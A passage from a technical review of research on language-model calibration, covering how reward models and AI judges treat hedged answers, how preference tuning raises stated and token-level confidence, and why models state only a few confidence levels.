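The product p·h measures how far the answer lies along the hedging direction. Suppose it is 4 for a hedged answer and 0 for its plain version, and the model subtracts half a point for each unit. The hedge then lowers the answer's score by 2 points. After the correction, the product is 0 for both answers, so the hedge doesn't lower the score as long as the rest of the list is the same.

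The correction nearly eliminated the loss of accuracy without lowering the reward models' average accuracy on a general test, which stayed at 70.1%. After the correction, the Skywork model based on Llama preferred the plain version of the correct MMLU answer 65% of the time on questions it could answer, but only 34% of the time on questions it got wrong. The penalty for hedging had hidden the information the model had about which questions it was likely to get wrong.

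This result is evidence against one version of the coarseness explanation. If two-way labels had destroyed all the information a reward model needs to reward hedges sensibly, removing a single direction could not have brought it back. But the result doesn't show what created the penalty, because raters' tastes, coarse labels and ordinary text could each produce the same direction.

Fein and colleagues got more mixed results from a related test, in which they attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to the correct answer to each question. They measured how closely each reward model's preferred confidence level tracked whether it had scored the correct answer above the wrong ones. They used words because some reward models favoured particular numbers on a 0 to 10 scale. This bias may also have affected the earlier results with numerical scores.

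Before correction, the correlation ranged from about zero to 0.35, so some reward models tended to favour higher confidence on questions they could answer. Fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. In the second model, these directions apparently encoded useful information about accuracy as well as a bias towards confidence, and a partial correction worked better.

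Fein and colleagues did not use the corrected reward models to tune a language model, so the effect on chatbots' wording remains untested.

### AI judges that meet hedges

Language models now supply many preference labels, so how they judge hedged answers matters as much as how people do. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five models as judges. In one task, each judge had to choose between a correct and an incorrect response to an instruction. The researchers added hedges to one response, both or neither, without changing the facts. The table shows how often each judge picked the correct response.

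| Judge | No hedges | Only the correct response hedged | Only the wrong response hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0% | 46.8% | 94.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3% | 58.0% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.5% | 72.0% | 95.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.9% | 86.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 88.3% | 96.2% |

Every judge was less accurate when the correct response was hedged and more accurate when the wrong response was hedged. A judge that penalises hedges can therefore do well on data in which most hedges appear in wrong responses. Developers who choose judges or reward models by their accuracy on such data could select ones that penalise hedging.

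The better judges were less affected here, but GPT-4o did worse in another task, where judges used a reference answer to decide whether a model's answer to a question was correct. Adding hedges to correct answers written by GPT-4 lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 92.7% to 73.7%. GPT-4 Turbo accepted slightly more of the same answers when they were hedged, which raised its accuracy from 86.5% to 88.5%.

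People did much better on this task. Nine human judges, three for each style of wording, marked 100 answers against reference answers. Their accuracy was 87.3% for both plain and emphatic answers and 87.0% for hedged ones. This small sample shows no sign that people penalise hedges when they have the reference answers and are asked to judge correctness.

That makes a fixed human dislike of hedging less likely. It fits better with Hosking's results, in which raters went wrong when they had to find the errors themselves. But the human judges were assessing whether answers were correct rather than which answer was better, so they could have found the hedges irritating and still marked the answers correctly.

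Hedges can change which model an AI judge prefers. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6% of the time. With hedges added, GPT-4o's answers won only 22.8% of the time.

All five judges are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may handle hedges better. But reward models trained on labels from judges like these could have learned to penalise hedging. The Skywork reward models, which were trained partly on language models' labels, lost 23 to 31 points when the correct answer was hedged. Neither study tested whether those labels caused the drop.

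### When hedges disappear from models' answers

Zhou and colleagues also looked for the training stage at which models start to favour certainty. They compared three related OpenAI models: a base model, one with supervised tuning and one with RLHF. The first two used more hedges than emphatic phrases, and the RLHF model did the reverse. The base and chat versions of Llama 2 differed in the same way, although the chat versions had been through supervised tuning as well as RLHF.

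Emphatic phrases became more common even though neither the raters nor the reward model favoured them over plain statements. A likely reason is that most of the prompts asked for an expression of certainty, which discouraged plain answers and left mainly emphatic and hedged ones. Of these two, the OpenAssistant reward model scored emphatic openings 2.7 points higher. When prompts made no such request, only about 5% of chatbots' answers contained any expression of certainty or doubt.

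Two of the smaller chatbots in the study, Llama 2 7B and Claude Instant, did not show this reversal and still used more hedges than emphatic phrases after tuning.

The timing fits both coarse labels and a bias against hedges, because both would take effect when the model learns from preferences. To tell them apart, researchers could repeat the test proposed earlier, in which the same raters use both a two-way form and a finer scale, on pairs that differ only in a hedge. Raters would judge the pairs with and without seeing the correct answer. If they stopped penalising hedges on wrong answers when they could see the correct one, that would suggest they had missed errors rather than disliked hedging. If the penalty was just as strong on the finer scale, finer labels alone would not remove it.

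## How does calibration change after training on human preferences?

If reward models give confident answers higher scores, a model tuned to maximise those scores should become more confident. Researchers can test this by asking a model the same questions before and after tuning. Token probabilities become less well calibrated in nearly every such comparison. Stated confidence also rises, but its calibration error sometimes falls because many base models state too little confidence before tuning.

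### The first measurements

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) is mainly about base models, but it includes a quick experiment on a model tuned with RLHF. The tuned model's token probabilities looked very miscalibrated, but a single adjustment, raising the temperature to 2.5, largely fixed them on several tests. This adjustment divides the model's raw score for each option by 2.5 before converting the scores to probabilities, which raises the odds between any two options to the power 1/2.5. Odds of 99 to 1 become about 6 to 1, so 99% confidence becomes 86%.

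Adjusting the temperature never changes which option the model ranks first or adds knowledge about the question. If one temperature works on several tests, the tuned model must still have much of the information that good calibration requires, though its probabilities are too extreme. According to the paper, heavier training might do damage that adjusting the temperature can't undo.

Raising the temperature doesn't fix the wording, though. Zhou and colleagues found that even at the maximum temperatures, the models produced emphatic phrases more often than hedges.

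OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report included calibration curves from before and after tuning. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, the report showed that post-training can hurt calibration even when accuracy improves.

These early results suggested that token probabilities were a poor guide to a tuned model's accuracy. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked models to state their confidence as a number instead. They tested five tuned models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on trivia, school science and questions designed around common misconceptions. Many companies don't reveal token probabilities, so the researchers estimated them by sampling ten answers to each question and taking the share that matched the most common one.

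Stated confidence had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than confidence estimated from sampled answers in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and question set. For GPT-4, the ECE on trivia questions was 0.024 with stated confidence and 0.078 with sampled answers. Both methods did poorly on questions about misconceptions, with ECEs of 0.350 and 0.445. Asking GPT-4 for four guesses with a probability for each reduced the 0.350 to 0.198, perhaps because the model had to consider alternatives.

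A lower ECE didn't always make the confidence more useful. Using Llama 2 70B's stated confidence cut its ECE on trivia from 0.151 to 0.071, but the stated confidence was less useful than the sampled answers for deciding which questions the model should answer or skip.

Tian and colleagues also compared the calibration of Llama 70B's token probabilities before and after RLHF, and found that RLHF generally made it worse. They did not make this comparison for stated confidence. Their main result is that a tuned model's stated confidence is often better calibrated than its token probabilities, but tuning could still have made the calibration of stated confidence worse.

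### Token probabilities in recent models

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, September 2026), the largest recent comparison, tested five base models and their tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions. It measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities in each answer, so that long answers aren't penalised for their length. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the paper's counts of right and wrong answers.

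| Model | ECE before tuning | ECE after | Accuracy of answers with at least 95% confidence, before | The same, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.097 | 0.378 | 96% | 75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.042 | 0.400 | 97% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.018 | 0.262 | 97% | 89% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.017 | 0.264 | 97% | 89% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.066 | 0.371 | 96% | 77% |

Before tuning, 95% confidence meant roughly what it should. Afterwards, up to a quarter of these answers were wrong.

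The paper's main finding is that tuning multiplied the number of confident errors by 10 to 35. For Mistral-7B, they rose from 97 to 1,366. Part of the increase arose because tuned models gave more high-confidence answers, both right and wrong. The fall in accuracy among high-confidence answers is therefore a better measure of the harm.

The paper's tables disagree, so the exact figures need some caution. Tuning lowers accuracy in the main results (from 52% to 42% for Mistral-7B) but raises it in the breakdown by question set. The ECE values also differ, but ECE at least triples in both versions for every model they cover, so the finding that tuning worsens calibration is fairly secure.

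Tuned models usually receive questions in a chat format, which marks the user's and assistant's turns, and base models don't. Some of the apparent effect of tuning could therefore come from the format. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separated the two effects using six pairs of base and tuned models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The average ECE was 0.062 for the base models, 0.193 for the tuned models without the chat format and 0.220 with it, so most of the increase came from tuning itself.

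Huang and colleagues drew the same conclusion about confident errors, but their numbers support it less well. Llama 3 8B made 18 such errors before tuning, 637 after tuning in the chat format and 108 after tuning without it. Dropping the chat format removed 85% of the increase for Llama 3 8B, 66% for Qwen3-8B and 49% for Mistral-7B. The comparison is also uneven because the base models' prompt included two example questions with answers and the tuned models' plain prompt had none.

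### Why base models start out calibrated

Base models learn by predicting text, and nobody trains them to be calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why they can be calibrated anyway. Suppose that, on some kind of question, a base model gives one answer a 70% probability each time, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could predict text better by lowering the probability a little whenever it reaches 70%. Training should make such an easy improvement, which would remove the gap.

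The argument holds only if the model can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer. Two predictions follow. Reward-based tuning should break calibration, because the model is no longer trained to match the frequencies in the text. Step-by-step reasoning should also break it, even in a base model, because the model can't predict where the reasoning will lead.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned first. Tuned models were not reliably calibrated in any style of answer. Comparing a tuned model that reasons first with a base model that answers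 immediately therefore mixes the effects of tuning and reasoning.

Tuned models can also become consistent in their mistakes. Huang and colleagues drew ten fresh answers to each question that a tuned model had confidently answered wrong. For 68% of these questions, the model gave the same wrong answer all ten times. A temperature correction applied to such a sample can't help, because a 100% share stays at 100% at any temperature.

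### Stated confidence rises, but its error can fall

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, August 2026) measured both kinds of confidence in the same three base models and their instruction-tuned versions. On three multiple-choice tests (school science, MMLU and common sense), each model first chose an answer and then gave a probability that it was correct. The table shows averages over the three tests, before and after tuning.

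| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79% → 79% | 46% → 56% | 0.45 → 0.33 | 0.04 → 0.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 66% → 71% | 70% → 93% | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.05 → 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72% → 76% | 48% → 91% | 0.25 → 0.16 | 0.05 → 0.09 |

Stated confidence rose in all nine combinations of model and test, and so did the ECE of token probability. But the ECE of stated confidence fell in six of the nine.

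On school science questions, Llama's accuracy was 82% before and after tuning, while its average stated confidence rose from 49% to 90%. It went from 33 points underconfident to 8 points overconfident, a smaller error in the opposite direction. Across the study, average stated confidence was below accuracy in eight of nine cases before tuning and above it in six of nine afterwards. Qwen remained underconfident on all three tests.

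Tuning would therefore look beneficial here if we measured only ECE, even though it produced the overconfidence that users complain about. The baseline is also uncertain because base models haven't learnt to follow requests, so a low number from one may reflect confusion about the task more than doubt about the answer.

Leng and colleagues avoided that problem by starting from models that had already been through supervised tuning, which also separates the effects of preference tuning from those of the earlier stage. As with the common-sense questions described earlier, ratings bunched near the top of the scale on five other sets of questions, both with a separate reward model and with DPO.

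They say in their summary that standard RLHF generally worsened calibration, but Llama 3 8B's calibration improved in 9 of 12 tests, as measured by the expected calibration error (ECE) of its stated confidence. The changes for Mistral-7B were mostly tiny. With DPO, ECE fell in 10 of 12 tests for a Llama 3 8B model and in half of the tests for Mistral-7B.

Better accuracy explains much of the fall in expected calibration error (ECE). On school mathematics with written reasoning, Llama's accuracy rose from 55% to 74% during RLHF, and its ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26. If a model is overconfident at every level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which here gives about 98.5% before RLHF and 99.6% after. The model was nearly certain of its answers both before and after, so its calibration improved only because more of them were right.

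Stated confidence was also a poor guide to which answers were right, both before and after RLHF. On the common-sense questions, Llama's AUROC was 0.59 before and 0.58 after, where 0.5 is chance. Preference tuning pushed the ratings together at the top of the scale, but the wider spread before tuning had been only weakly related to correctness.

### Confidence in the model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues got a worse result for stated confidence. When they asked the models for a percentage, the average ECE rose from 0.39 in base models to 0.61 in tuned models using the chat format, with increases for all six models.

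The results probably differ from Proskurina's because the two studies asked different questions. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for the model's confidence in each of four options in turn, three of which were wrong. A model that states 85% for every option would have an ECE of 0.60 on such a test. Proskurina and colleagues asked only about the option the model had chosen, which was usually right, so a general rise in confidence did less harm to calibration or even improved it.

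Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then tested whether tuned models' confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They showed the models the same question and answer in two ways, once with the answer as the assistant's own reply and once with it as part of the user's message. Confidence stated as a percentage was on average 18 points higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own. With a scale of phrases from "very low" to "very high", the difference was 27 points. On the percentage scale, the difference ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 points for Qwen3 30B.

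The researchers inserted every option into the assistant's turn, so the models hadn't produced most of these answers themselves. The effect therefore can't come from the model having reasons for its choice. Instead, it suggests that tuned models have learnt to treat whatever the assistant has written as probably correct, which may usually be a safe assumption in the conversations used for tuning.

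Because of this bias, moving the answer into the user's message before asking for confidence partly corrects the miscalibration without retraining. It lowered the average ECE by 0.18 for percentages and 0.26 for phrases. When a user asks a chatbot "Are you sure?", the answer is still in the chatbot's own message, where stated confidence is less well calibrated on average.

### Which training stage is responsible?

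Released chat models usually go through several stages of training, so comparing the first and last versions can't show what preference tuning contributed. Huang and colleagues examined each stage separately using Tülu 3 8B, an open model whose developers published every intermediate version. The table shows how many of the same 22,267 questions each version answered wrongly with a token probability of at least 95%.

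| Latest stage | Confident errors | Accuracy of answers with at least 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 96% |
| Supervised tuning | 258 | 92% |
| Preference tuning (DPO) | 621 | 88% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 852 | 87% |

Every training stage added confident errors. Supervised tuning roughly quadrupled them, the largest proportional increase, while preference tuning added 363, the largest absolute increase. Answers averaged about three tokens at every stage, so length can't explain the rise.

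In a second series, ending in the model Zephyr, confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after supervised tuning and rose to 655 after DPO. The drop is misleading because the supervised model answered in full sentences. Ordinary words such as "the" and "official" have plausible alternatives, which pulled the average probability below 95% even when the name itself had a very high probability. Huang and colleagues therefore also measured how widely the model's probability was spread at the first word of the answer. That spread shrank by 37% during supervised tuning and by a further 65% during DPO.

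Supervised tuning can improve calibration. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) took a version of Qwen3-4B already trained with reinforcement learning and tuned it further in three ways on the same data. Supervised tuning cut the ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.88. DPO and the common reinforcement-learning method GRPO made confidence less reliable.

They measured the model's confidence using token probabilities. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

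Xie and colleagues explain the result much as Nakkiran and colleagues explain calibration in base models. Supervised tuning rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its data. If 70% of the answers of some kind are correct, the loss is lowest when the model gives "Yes" a probability of 70%. Xie and colleagues attribute the harm from the other two methods to the amplification of small preferences described earlier.

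That explanation depends on what the data contain. Xie's training examples included the same question used to measure confidence. Ordinary supervised tuning data consist largely of good answers, and training on those does little to make a model express doubt. This difference in data could be why the same kind of training repaired calibration in one study and damaged it in the other.

For models that reason before answering, the apparent effect of training on calibration also depends on when researchers measure confidence. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compares supervised tuning, reinforcement learning and a method in which a model learns from a teacher's feedback on the model's own attempts. The model tuned by reinforcement learning was poorly calibrated before it began to reason, but after it finished, its confidence identified reliable attempts better than that of the other two.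 The supervised model's confidence was most useful partway through reasoning, for deciding when to stop.

Preference tuning thus contributes to overconfident token probabilities, but it isn't the only source. These comparisons also provide only limited evidence about human judgement, because the labels in UltraFeedback, the dataset used to tune Zephyr, came from AI models.

### Does right-or-wrong grading explain it?

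In 2025, Kalai and colleagues proposed an alternative explanation for confident guessing that doesn't involve human raters. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" a zero, the same score as a wrong answer. A guess with even a 10% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know", and developers who train for such scores end up rewarding confident guesses. They suggest changing the grading so that a confident error is penalized more than "I don't know".

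The argument explains well what happens to token probabilities. Suppose a model is well calibrated and gives the answer 1903 a probability of 60% and 1905 a probability of 40%. If it answers in those proportions, it will be right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, compared with 60% if it always answers 1903. A reward for right answers therefore pushes the model's probability for 1903 towards 100%, although the chance that 1903 is correct is still 60%. The last stage of Tülu 3's training, which added more confident errors, used this kind of reward.

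Grading by a checker explains the loss of hedged wording less well. A checker that accepts "1903" will normally also accept "I think it was 1903", so the grade gives the model no reason to drop the hedge. It penalises uncertainty only when the model refuses to answer. The penalties described in the previous section are a more likely explanation for why hedges disappear from answers that the model still gives.

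Timing is also a problem for the argument, because 558 of the 789 additional confident errors in the Tülu 3 series appeared before the stage that used right-or-wrong rewards. A defender could reply that developers use benchmark scores to choose their data and settings at every stage. This is plausible, but the stage comparisons don't test it.

### What happens when the labels stay the same

Huang and colleagues came close to testing the effect of two-way labels when they trained Mistral-7B with DPO for up to ten passes over the same pairs. The expected calibration error (ECE) of its token probabilities rose from 0.282 after the first pass to 0.410 after the tenth, and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%. The labels never changed, so the extra confidence came from training that kept widening the gap between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers.

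This fits the earlier account of how DPO lets gaps grow without limit. Huang and colleagues then imposed a limit that was tighter where the starting model was less certain. After ten passes, accuracy was still 47.6%, and there were 1,480 confident errors instead of 2,137. The ECE was 0.363, lower than 0.410 but still high. After a single pass, the limit made almost no difference because the gaps hadn't yet grown enough to reach it.

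A soft label would also set a finite limit, so it might have a similar benefit, but the experiment changed only the training loss, not the labels. None of the before-and-after studies described here trained the same model on coarse and fine versions of the same judgements and then compared calibration. So although they show that tuning raises confidence, they can't show how much of the rise is due to coarse labels.

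Developers could run that comparison most easily, but they now publish few calibration results of any kind. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. Each report included results from dozens of tests, but none included calibration results. They did the check around May 2026, so it doesn't cover models released since, and they didn't intend it to be exhaustive, so it may have missed isolated cases.

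## Why do models state only a few levels of confidence?

Current models state only a few levels of confidence, as the flattening form of the hypothesis predicts. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models 3,136 questions about academic subjects, school mathematics and common misconceptions, and had them rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Each model used 15 to 28 of the 101 values, and its three most common values covered 78% to 92% of its answers.

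| Model | Distinct values | Most common value | Share of answers | Right when giving that value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28 | 90 | 35.6% | 79% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 24 | 90 | 38.9% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% |
| Qwen3-235B | 19 | 95 | 51.2% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17 | 100 | 68.4% | 79% |
| Qwen3-30B | 15 | 100 | 55.8% | 71% |

Gemini gave a confidence of 100 for about two thirds of its answers, and a fifth of those were wrong. It was right 78% of the time overall, so an answer at 100 was barely more reliable than its average answer.

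Dai and Wang measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones using meta-d′, a measure from psychology. Suppose 80% of a model's right answers and 30% of its wrong ones have confidence above a threshold, such as 90%. They convert each share into a position on the standard bell curve (0.842 and −0.524) and subtract the second from the first to get 1.37. A model whose confidence carries no information scores zero. To adjust for how hard the questions are, they divide meta-d′ by d′, a matching figure for the task itself. The result is the M-ratio, and a value of 1 means the model's confidence captures all the information behind its answers. The six models' M-ratios ranged from 0.62 for Qwen3-30B to 0.92 for GPT-5.2.

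These measures of separation need some caution because Gemini's figures are inconsistent. Dai and Wang report an AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini. But if its answers at 100 are right 79% of the time and all its answers 78% of the time, its AUROC can't exceed about 0.57, even if its other confidence values rank the remaining answers perfectly. Calculating the limit separately for each set of questions raises it to at most 0.64. Qwen3-30B's figures conflict in the same way. The counts of distinct confidence values don't depend on these calculations.

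### What happens when the scale changes

Dai and Wang repeated the test with shorter scales and a seventh model, Llama 3 8B. All seven models had their highest M-ratio on the 0–20 scale and their lowest on the 0–5 scale.

| Scale | Average M-ratio |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.70 |
| 0–10 | 0.77 |
| 0–20 | 0.82 |
| 0–50 | 0.77 |
| 0–100 | 0.76 |

Each of the 21 values on the 0–20 scale corresponds to a multiple of 5 on the 0–100 scale, and those multiples already made up 89% to 97% of the models' answers there. The shorter scale therefore adds no new levels, so any improvement must come mainly from how the models spread their answers over the existing ones.

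The models also kept choosing multiples of 5 when the scale had unusual endpoints. On a scale from 0 to 73, multiples of 5 made up 71% to 83% of the answers, though they are only about a fifth of the whole numbers in that range. On a scale from 3 to 38, they made up 58% to 68% of the answers, and 9% to 21% of answers fell clearly outside the permitted range.

When the scale ran from 60 (no confidence) to 100 (certainty), the models didn't spread their answers across it. The middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's answers spanned 3% of the range, or little more than one point. The models seem to tend to give particular numbers near 100, however the prompt defines them.

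### Is the finer signal missing or unspoken?

A model might state only a few levels of confidence because it has no finer sense of its own accuracy, or because it has one but doesn't express it in its wording. The probabilities behind the stated number may contain a finer signal. A model that writes "95" has also given some probability to other digits. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, averaged over these alternatives. If a model gives 80% probability to 9 and 20% to 8 as the first digit, and 100% to 5 as the second, its averaged confidence is 93 instead of 95.

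Qwen3-32B stated at most 12 distinct confidence values on any of four classification tasks. Averaging turned these into between 630 and 2,227 values per task, but the extra levels did little to help separate right answers from wrong ones, raising the average AUROC only from 0.661 to 0.670. The finer values were more useful for choosing a cut-off. On a task of judging whether film reviews were positive, a user who wanted 98% accuracy would have to discard 40% of the answers using the stated values and 28% using the averaged ones.

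Researchers have found a stronger signal in the model's internal activity. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* sampled 50 answers to each question, recorded the share that were right, and fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal activity, to predict that share. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe explained 55% of the variation in accuracy between held-out questions, even though the prompt did not mention confidence. When the researchers grouped questions by accuracy, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy.

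The direction for this accuracy signal is nearly perpendicular to the one for stated confidence. Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so this result is less striking than it sounds. It also depends on the method. When the researchers defined each direction as the difference between average activity in high and low cases, the two were partly aligned (a cosine of up to 0.26) if the model only rated its confidence. If the model solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, meaning the directions were largely opposite.

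The mismatch between accuracy and stated confidence appears in a base model, so later preference tuning can't have created it. The direction for stated confidence also survives tuning. Adding the base model's direction to the tuned Llama 3.1 8B's activity, or subtracting it, could move average stated confidence from 88% to anywhere between 11% and 96%. Using the accuracy signal to decide how much to add or subtract reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven. This is good evidence that at least some of the finer signal is present in the model but missing from the confidence it states.

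Asking a model to state its confidence on a finer scale can reveal some of the information that coarse levels leave out. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 nano answer each question 16 times and chose the final answer by vote. Plain voting was 73.1% accurate. Weighting the votes by confidence raised accuracy to 75.3% with three verbal levels and 78.3% with scores from 0 to 10. They tested only this one model and offer the result as an illustration.

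Models can also express doubt in words but fail to do so in numbers. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B short puzzles. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, and we know only that it isn't in the white one. If asked whether the pencil is in the blue box, the model should say it "might" be. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of such cases when it answered in words, but gave the top score in 80% of them when it rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

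The researchers then strengthened 20 internal features that promote words such as "might". This corrected 32 of 34 errors in words, but only 1 of 241 errors in numbers. The wording of the task may explain part of the difference, because a model can be completely certain that a puzzle doesn't settle the question.

### What the stated number follows

If a model's sense of its accuracy has little influence on the confidence number it states, something else must set that number. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that raise it. They collected wrong answers in which two small tuned models had stated high confidence, replaced each answer with the correct one, and kept the cases in which confidence then fell. By comparing the model's activity before and after the replacement, they identified the internal connections that favoured high numbers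 over low ones.

Removing 3,000 connections from each model, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of its preference for high numbers. Adjusting the ten most important components then lowered ECE on a set of factual questions from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen2.5-3B, and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama 3.2 3B.

The near-perfect result for Llama may partly reflect more flattening. Its Brier score at that setting was 0.161, almost exactly what a model would get if it always stated 20% confidence and was right 20% of the time. A weaker adjustment gave a better Brier score (0.146) but a worse ECE (0.063). Zhao and colleagues studied only tuned models, so their work doesn't show which stage of training produced these components.

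Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked whether stated confidence is an estimate of accuracy. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. Each model was then shown its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know". The models gave their ratings before being told about this choice.

Stated confidence predicted the later choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 AUROC over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format. After a temperature adjustment, token probability predicted both about equally well.

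Even if stated confidence were purely an estimate of accuracy, it would predict a model's choices better than it predicts whether the answers are right. If a model withholds every answer below 60% confidence, its confidence predicts its choices perfectly, but an answer at 60% can still be right or wrong. To address this objection, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for. In the four models that answered without reasoning first, the remainder still predicted the choice (a median AUROC of 0.64) but not whether the answer was right (0.49). So stated confidence contains something related to commitment that isn't evidence about accuracy.

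Kumaran also examined the internal activity of Gemma 4 31B immediately after it answered. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that disrupting activity at this point disrupts the confidence rating. A probe of this activity had an AUROC of 0.94 for predicting whether the model would later stand by its answer, but only 0.66 for predicting whether the answer was right. The activity along the probe's direction fell into two clusters. The smaller contained 15.7% of the questions, close to the 15.3% on which the model later withheld its answer.

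If a model's stated confidence comes largely from a yes-or-no state of this kind, it would be expected to take only a few levels. On one set of questions, Gemma 4 gave a confidence of exactly 100 more than 98% of the time. But all eight models had been tuned, and Kumaran leaves open which kind of training ties confidence to commitment.

### Four explanations and what they predict for base models

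Researchers have suggested several causes of flattening, and base models offer a way to tell them apart.

| Proposed cause | What base models should do |
|---|---|
| Round numbers are common in pretraining text | Favour round numbers for any purpose |
| Models imitate how people word confidence | Favour round, high numbers when stating confidence |
| Preference tuning rewards the top of the scale | Use more of the scale than tuned models do |
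| The prompt's scale and examples set the levels | Change their levels when the prompt changes |

Models may state only a few levels of confidence because round numbers are common in pretraining text. Dai and Wang favour this explanation because the token probabilities that two open models gave to multiples of 5 correlated above 0.9 with how often the models stated them. But a model's statements come from its token probabilities, so the two would match wherever the preference for round numbers came from. Dai and Wang also tested no base models, so their results don't show whether the preference exists before post-training.

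Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, compared base and tuned models on a different task, by calculating the probability that each model in 15 pairs assigned to every whole number when asked for a random one. Base models gave multiples of 10 between 0.92 and 1.12 times the probability they would have if all numbers were equally likely, while tuned models gave them at most 0.12 times that probability. Base models thus showed no general preference for round numbers. Tuned models avoided the numbers they favour when stating confidence, perhaps because round numbers don't look random. How common a number is in text can't explain both patterns, so a model's choice must also depend on what the number is for.

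In all 15 pairs, tuning made the models' choices less even. In the most extreme case, the tuned Gemma 3 4B assigned nearly all its probability to 17 when choosing a number from 1 to 30. Tuning can therefore narrow the range of numbers a model uses even on a task that doesn't involve confidence.

**Imitation of human wording.** Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) found in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* that models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, in multiples of 5, and suggested that the models were imitating how people express confidence. This explanation fits Ansari's results better, because people use round numbers for confidence but don't favour them everywhere.

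Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, tried to trace stated confidence back to training examples. For each question, they retrieved ten examples similar to the question and answer, and ten similar to the request for confidence and the model's reply. They then estimated which examples had more influence on the stated number. For OLMo 2 13B, the confidence examples had more influence in about 56% of the comparisons, which suggests some imitation of confidence wording. For OLMo 2 7B, the question-and-answer examples had more influence in about 59%. The researchers didn't test base models, and their method doesn't explain why a model states 95 more often than 93.

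**Preference tuning.** Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test, in which 30 base and tuned models rated their confidence from 0 to 10. The smaller base models often gave ratings close to 8 or 10, so their ratings varied little even before any preference tuning. Larger base models varied their ratings more. Tuned models generally gave higher ratings, and their average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.287, compared with 0.191 for base models.

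The spread of ratings can also shrink between generations of base models. The standard deviation of the ratings was 1.23 points for the 14B base model of Qwen2.5 and 0.71 for that of Qwen3. Preference tuning may still add to the flattening. Leng and colleagues found that ratings moved towards the top of the scale during that stage alone, and that reward models favoured high ratings. But preference tuning can't be the only cause, and perhaps isn't even the main one in small models.

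The prompt is one possible explanation. Zhang and colleagues showed their base models two worked examples, each with a confidence rating. When both examples had the same rating, the models' ratings tended to cluster at a few values. Very high ratings in the examples pushed the models' ratings up. This explanation predicts such effects in base models, but they make it harder to compare base models with tuned models, which received different prompts.

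The levels that a researcher counts therefore depend partly on the prompt. Even praise, criticism or an irrelevant remark before the question raised the models' stated confidence. But the prompt can't be the only cause, since models still often chose multiples of 5 on scales designed to discourage them.

The evidence best fits a combination of causes. Models probably learn from human text to state confidence in round numbers, the prompt affects which of those numbers they give, and tuning shifts their answers towards higher confidence. All of this could happen even if the raters' labels were not coarse.

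### Why the resemblance to human rounding proves little

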